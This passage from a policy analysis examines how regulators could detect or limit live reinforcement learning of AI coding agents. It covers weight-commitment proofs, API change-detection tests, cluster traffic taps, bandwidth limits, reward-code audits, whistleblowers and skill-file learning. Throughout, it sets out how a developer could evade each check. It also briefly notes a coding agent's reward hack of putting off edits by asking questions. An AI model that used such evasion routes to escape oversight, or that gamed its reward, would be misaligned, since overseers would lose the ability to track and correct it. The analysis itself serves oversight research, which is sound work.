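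A more serious weakness of TOPLOC against a live loop is that a fingerprint shows that the committed model has processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A developer could serve customers with an undeclared new version, then run the committed version over the finished transcripts and submit the resulting fingerprints. This takes one forward pass, or about a third of the compute for training on the same text.

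Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by making the random choices repeatable. A model normally picks each token partly at random, and software generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed. An inspector who knows the seed can predict almost exactly what the committed model would have written. In their tests, over 98 percent of an honest provider's tokens matched the inspector's. The method, Token-DiFR, needed 300 tokens to detect a model quantised to 4 bits with almost perfect accuracy, and 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler faults, such as storing intermediate results with fewer digits. When the honest providers used several types of chip, the standard version of the test was poor at detecting a small change in how randomly one of the models chose its tokens.

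One live update is probably closer to the subtle faults than to 4-bit quantisation. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured six open-weight models during agentic reinforcement learning and found that each step changed the stored value of only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain the reason in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. Chips usually run models in a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, so rounding removes any adjustment smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. The training software keeps a more precise copy, where small adjustments add up until they are large enough to change the stored value. A developer whose commitment is three months old would therefore be much easier to catch than one whose commitment is five hours old.

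TOPLOC and Token-DiFR also require the inspector to hold the weights, which companies like Cursor would be reluctant to hand over. Two newer methods don't require this. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and, while answering, records the scores the model used to choose each token, which takes about a kilobyte per token. Auditors pose as ordinary customers and reveal themselves only after they receive an answer. The provider must then prove that the answer came from the model whose hash it published.

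*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets anyone check an answer without seeing the weights, the hidden instructions or the model's private reasoning. Producing a proof took about 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while checking one took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. By default, the method tolerates errors in just under half of a response's computation or tokens, because Song designed it to catch providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model.

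A single live update might also pass Song's check because the check allows for rounding error in each operation. Suppose 1 percent of a layer's weights move by half a percent in random directions. The layer's output then changes by roughly 0.05 percent, while 16-bit rounding can shift a number by up to 0.4 percent. Training doesn't move weights at random, so the true effect may be larger. Still, a method that reliably catches a lower-compute substitute could miss a small update.

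### When new versions are normal

A developer that registers every new version would pass even a perfect check. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce up to 1,752 commitments a year, and each answer would match the version that produced it. An inspector would learn when the weights changed, but not whether the new weights fix a security problem, add a programming language or make an agent ask for approval less often.

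Frequent releases also add work to the checks. With Song's method, each new set of weights needs its own commitment and a setup proof, which for the 0.6-billion-parameter model was larger than the proof for a response. With TOPLOC or Token-DiFR, the inspector must keep every version, or get it back from the developer, to recompute old answers.

The inspector could ask the developer to account for each change by showing the training that produced it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that would help. During fine-tuning, AFTUNE records the values passing between blocks of the model's layers and gives the customer their hashes. The customer then picks a few blocks and training steps, and a secure processor recomputes only those. Such records from a live loop could show that an update followed from the declared data and rewards, but the inspector would still have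 to judge whether those rewards were legal.

A regulator could also limit how often developers may change a model's weights. With one release a month, a developer could make only 12 fully on-policy updates a year from customer sessions. It could make many more updates from each month's sessions, but all except the first would use data from an older version, which Jackson and colleagues consider harder to train on. If the limit applied only to public releases, the developer could also update a model more often using its own staff's sessions. The main drawback of a limit would be slower repairs. An exception for urgent safety fixes would give developers a reason to label more updates as safety fixes.

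### Testing a model from outside

Outsiders can test a model for changes without the developer's help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the test compares their averages at two different times. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the test detected a single step of fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters were harder to detect because they changed the weights far less.

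The researchers used the method to monitor 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Most of the providers they contacted about changes either didn't reply or wouldn't give details, and one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or software. Only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

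*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a later method that needs only the model's output tokens. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, so that the model sometimes answers with one and sometimes with the other, even with deliberate randomness turned off. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. After a single step of fine-tuning, the test rated a changed model more suspicious than an unchanged one 87 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.87). Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services.

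These results are encouraging for catching a live loop, because each fine-tuning step used a single conversation and a learning rate similar to those common in reinforcement learning. But the field studies looked for services that stay the same for days and then change. The first compared one day of hourly samples with the next, so if a live loop released a new version every five hours, each day's samples would mix about five versions. The second required at least four days of stability before and after a change, but the same loop could release about 19 versions in four days. With either method, a steadily changing model might therefore just look noisy.

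More frequent sampling could solve this, and at the prices in the first study, two dozen requests an hour would cost only a few dollars a year. But *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that B3IT may have to find new tied prompts after each change, which in a live loop could mean several searches a day. Cursor also serves Composer through its editor and an automatic setting that chooses between models, so an outsider may not be able to turn off randomness or even know which model answered.

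*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reviews several model-identification tests that were built to catch providers who secretly swap one model for another. A company that trains its model on live user sessions, however, would say that it has served the same model all along. The review also cites a study that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions.

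An inspector could instead test for the behaviour the rule restricts. She could give the product the same coding tasks every month and count how often it asks for approval. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, detecting a drop in that rate from 60 to 55 percent would take about 1,600 tasks each month. The test wouldn't show what caused the drop, but it would work however often the weights changed.

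### Session logs and new weights on the move

If the inspector can examine a developer's stored logs, some details would suggest reinforcement learning. On-policy training requires knowing which version of the model wrote a session and which tokens came from the model. PPO also compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote it, so many training systems store the original probabilities with the text. A team that reads complaints or counts active users has little need for these probabilities.

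But a developer can easily train without the stored probabilities. If it keeps the old checkpoint, it can recompute them with one forward pass, which in the worked example would occupy about 45 more chips. REINFORCE doesn't need them. Developers also have innocent reasons to record the model version, such as tracing a bug to a particular release.

Verification can create records that would otherwise suggest training. Under *IMMACULATE*, an honest provider stores the model's scores for every token, and a trainer can use those scores to calculate the probabilities PPO needs. For the 5 billion tokens in one cycle of the worked example, the scores would take about 5 terabytes. An inspector who required these records could no longer treat them as a sign of training.

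Sending new weights to the serving chips is a more specific sign, since serving customers doesn't otherwise require it. Sending a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon data-centre regions takes 87.5 minutes, according to Jiang and colleagues, and repeating that every five hours would be hard to overlook. But a live loop only has to send the weights that have changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky reduced each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the serving chips ended up with exactly the same weights as a full transfer would have given them. A file that small could pass for a routine software update unless the inspector could open it and see that it listed positions and values in the model's weight matrices.

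*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would let an inspector check a cluster's past traffic. Taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would hash all the traffic, and the operator would have to keep the original data. The inspector could then pick hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where software would check it without showing it to the inspector. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false record.

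Random sampling works less well for rare transfers. In the worked example, a day's traffic might include 800,000 customer sessions and five transfers of new weights. A sample of 3,200 records would have about a 2 percent chance of including any of the five, so the inspector should examine large or unexplained transfers first.

If the training and serving chips are in the same cluster, the new weights never cross the taps. But the taps would still record customers' requests and the answers, and an inspector could replay them on the committed weights with a method like Token-DiFR. The developer would then have to declare its new versions or risk a mismatch. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model within a few months. They treat replaying the recorded work as a separate problem and leave it to others.

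### Limits on bandwidth between chips

Inspectors could also try to prevent training by slowing the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections could still carry text, which is much smaller than the gradients that pods exchange in large training runs. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they estimate that a pod needs 131 gigabytes per second for gradients but only 85 kilobytes per second for the tokens it reads when serving users.

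Better training methods could narrow this gap. Pods can train separately for a while before they exchange results, and they can compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart assume the two methods together might reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, and suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second, about a hundredth of what training would then need. Loading Llama at that speed would take 75 days, so they would allow occasional fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. O'Gara and colleagues discuss similar limits that would fix the group of chips in advance or cap how many can work together.

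The limit works against large runs because they need many pods, but the updates in the worked example need only 135 chips on average, barely more than one pod. A developer that trained on slightly fewer tokens could do all the updates inside a single pod, where connections are fast. Memory may be a tighter constraint. Full training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or nearly 17 terabytes for a model as large as Composer 2, while 128 H100s have about 10 terabytes. To use less memory, the developer could train a low-rank adapter or a smaller model.

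The sessions still have to reach the training pod. At Scher and Thiergart's cautious estimate of 17 bits per token, sending 5 billion tokens over a connection of 1 megabit per second would take almost 24 hours. They expect that text can be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would cut this to under an hour and a half. Sending back a 3-gigabyte file of changed weights would take 6.7 hours, and a 140-megabyte file for a 7-billion-parameter model only 19 minutes. A developer that waited for the fast connection every 48 hours could still release about 180 versions a year.

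Bandwidth limits would therefore slow a live loop but not stop it. Scher and Thiergart warn that the limits could fail if developers start spending most of their training compute on generating data, which is inference and needs little bandwidth. They rate the approach as highly feasible within two years, though it needs new network equipment, cameras, regular inspections and perhaps metal enclosures to block hidden radios.

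The limits would be more useful combined with weight commitments. If new weights can normally enter a pod only through the fast connection, an inspector can supervise that transfer and check the hash. Small updates could still arrive through the slow connection, so she would also have to test the pod's answers between transfers.

### What the developer rewards

An inspector needs the developer's own records to find out why weights changed. Finding customer sessions on a training server isn't enough, because a company may use the same logs for several purposes. The table compares some of these purposes.

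| Use of the session logs | What changes | What the training rewards or teaches | What a release test would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | A separate classifier | Labelling a message correctly as spam or not | Spam missed and genuine messages blocked |
| Safety fix | The agent's weights or a separate filter | Refusing a harmful request or avoiding a dangerous command | Harmful actions and unnecessary refusals |
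| Text prediction | The agent's weights | Predicting the next token of a stored session | Prediction errors and general ability |
| Agent training | The agent's weights | Completing tasks that take many steps | Tasks completed, edits kept and requests for approval |

Training a spam filter is easy to distinguish from training the agent because it doesn't change the agent's weights. Safety fixes are harder to distinguish because they can use the same reinforcement-learning code as agent training. A developer might penalise the agent for deleting files without permission, which should make it more cautious. The developer might also penalise unnecessary questions and describe this as fixing an annoying fault. When Cursor changed its reward function to stop Composer from putting off edits by asking questions, it fixed a reward hack and also prevented the agent's questions from becoming more and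 more frequent.

The inspector could test which behavior a reward encourages by running the reward code on matched sessions. Suppose an agent repairs the date function in two sessions with identical results, but asks for approval four times in one and never in the other. If the code gives 1 for a working repair and subtracts 0.05 for each request, the sessions score 0.8 and 1. Training on that reward would make approval requests rarer, whatever the developer calls the reward. The same test would work with a judge or a learned reward model, where the inspector can't tell from the code how sessions will be scored.

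She would also have to check how the developer selects its training data, because it could reward both sessions equally but train only on those without approval requests. She would have to track how the agent's behaviour changes after each update too, because a reward with no term for approval can still affect whether the agent asks for it, as happened with Composer's questions.

Records of A/B tests can help connect these pieces. Any software company might track the measures that Jackson and colleagues used, such as how often edits persisted. But these measures point to a live loop if the tests repeatedly compare successive checkpoints of one model and the same measures feed into its reward. Terms of service are weaker evidence because they show only which sessions a developer may train on.

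A developer that wants to break the rule can keep a clean copy of its reward code to show inspectors. Replaying an update with that code, as with AFTUNE's records, would expose the substitution if the replay produced different weights. Inspectors would need the training data and the checkpoints from before and after the update. AFTUNE was also designed for customers who outsource fine-tuning, not for inspectors facing a hostile developer.

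### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues count them among six layers of verification, along with national intelligence, network taps, sensors and security features in the chips. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. But Scher and Thiergart expect both interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim.

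A live loop is hard to run without several teams knowing about it. The loop Jackson and colleagues describe spans the editor, the data pipelines, the training code and the release system. If 12 people understand what such a loop is for and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 46 percent. This assumes that they decide independently, but they may not, because they depend on the same employer for their pay, share a culture and fear dismissal.

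Separate interviews can also reveal contradictions. An engineer who maintains the release system could say how often the weights change, and one who maintains the reward code could say what earns a reward, even if neither knows that the combination is illegal. However, an engineer who works on only one part may honestly believe that it serves a permitted purpose, and a company that uses AI agents to run its training would need fewer people to know anything about it.

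So far, people have been a better source of information than technical checks. The public learned about Cursor's live training from its staff's blog posts and interviews. But Cursor had no reason to hide a legal method it was proud of, so its openness is weak evidence of how much would come out under a ban.

### Learning outside the weights

A developer can also make an agent learn from its customers without changing any weights. The lessons can go into a memory that the agent searches, into the instructions in its prompt, or into skill files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of task. The agent sees a short description of each skill and loads the full text when needed.

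Microsoft introduced a system of this kind for its Foundry platform in November 2026. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, by Komma, Kim and colleagues, describes a customer-service agent that was asked to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier. The agent promised a full refund, although its instructions included a $5 fee for cancellations after two hours. The logs recorded no error, and the agent had made the same mistake in other conversations that week.

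The system, called Skill Optimization, reads a sample of traces, which are records of the agent's requests, reasoning, tool calls and answers. It labels each trace as acceptable or in need of improvement, and a language model writes down what the agent should learn from it. The model must support each lesson with quotations. The software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the trace, and any lesson left without quotations. A planner then decides which skills to create or change. In the example, the lesson about the fee became part of a section on cancellations.

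Like live reinforcement learning, this process has few repeated attempts to compare, because customers rarely ask exactly the same question twice. So the system compares each trace with others from the same batch that had the opposite outcome. It looks for differences in how the agent built its answers, such as a missing field or steps in the wrong order. Komma and colleagues find the comparison most useful when the agent had the right information but presented it badly.

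If the developer has set up an evaluation, the system tests the new skill on traces it didn't learn from. It also scans the skill for security problems and saves it as a read-only version. The developer then decides whether to attach it to the agent. On Microsoft's internal benchmarks, the skills raised scores by 9.2 points on average and by as much as 19.9 points on new questions. The benchmarks imitate common business tasks, so the results don't show that skill files can teach an agent to work alone for hours.

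Personal agents may not always need weight updates to learn a user's preferences. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, memory methods learned a single user's preference about as quickly as weight training did.

None of the checks on weights would catch this. The weights' hash stays the same, and if an inspector recomputes an answer from the full prompt, including the skill file, the result matches the original. TOPLOC can detect a changed prompt, but only if the inspector knows what the prompt should have been. Song's method commits the provider to its hidden instructions as well as its weights, so the provider would need a new commitment if it added a skill to those instructions, but not if a customer sent a skill with its own request. Outside tests might show that a service had changed, but not whether the cause was a new instruction or new weights.

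The compute is also small and looks like ordinary inference. If a model the size of Composer 2.5 read 1,000 traces of 30,000 tokens each, it would use about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.2 percent of the compute for one live update in the worked example. There are no backward passes, gradients or new checkpoints for an audit to find.

An inspector can read skill files, and an instruction in one for a coding assistant to run commands without asking is much clearer evidence than a change in a billion weights. Foundry's unchangeable versions would also show when the instruction appeared and which traces led to it. A memory with millions of entries would be harder to check because the effect may depend on which entries the agent retrieves.

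Whether a tools-only rule covers this learning depends on whether the rule regulates training or the finished system. A rule against training autonomous agents would probably not cover it, because the model's weights never change. The European Commission's narrower definition counts only compute used for parameter updates, so it would exclude all the compute used for this learning. Aguirre's broader test for autonomy also covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous, such as by attaching a text file.

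ControlAI's draft bill, which bans rewarding certain dangerous behaviour in any kind of training, falls somewhere between the two. Skill Optimization tests whether a new file improves the agent's scores. This test has much the same purpose as a reward, but a court might not consider the process training. If a court did, the ban could also apply to a manager who reads customer complaints and rewrites the agent's instructions by hand.

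A regulator could avoid that problem by limiting what an agent may do without approval, whether the permission comes from its weights, its memory or a skill file. Such a limit matters most for an assistant that can already complete a job when someone approves each step, since one new sentence in a skill file might remove the approvals. If a customer of the model's developer attaches the file, an inspector who visits only the developer would find the registered weights unchanged and might never see the file.
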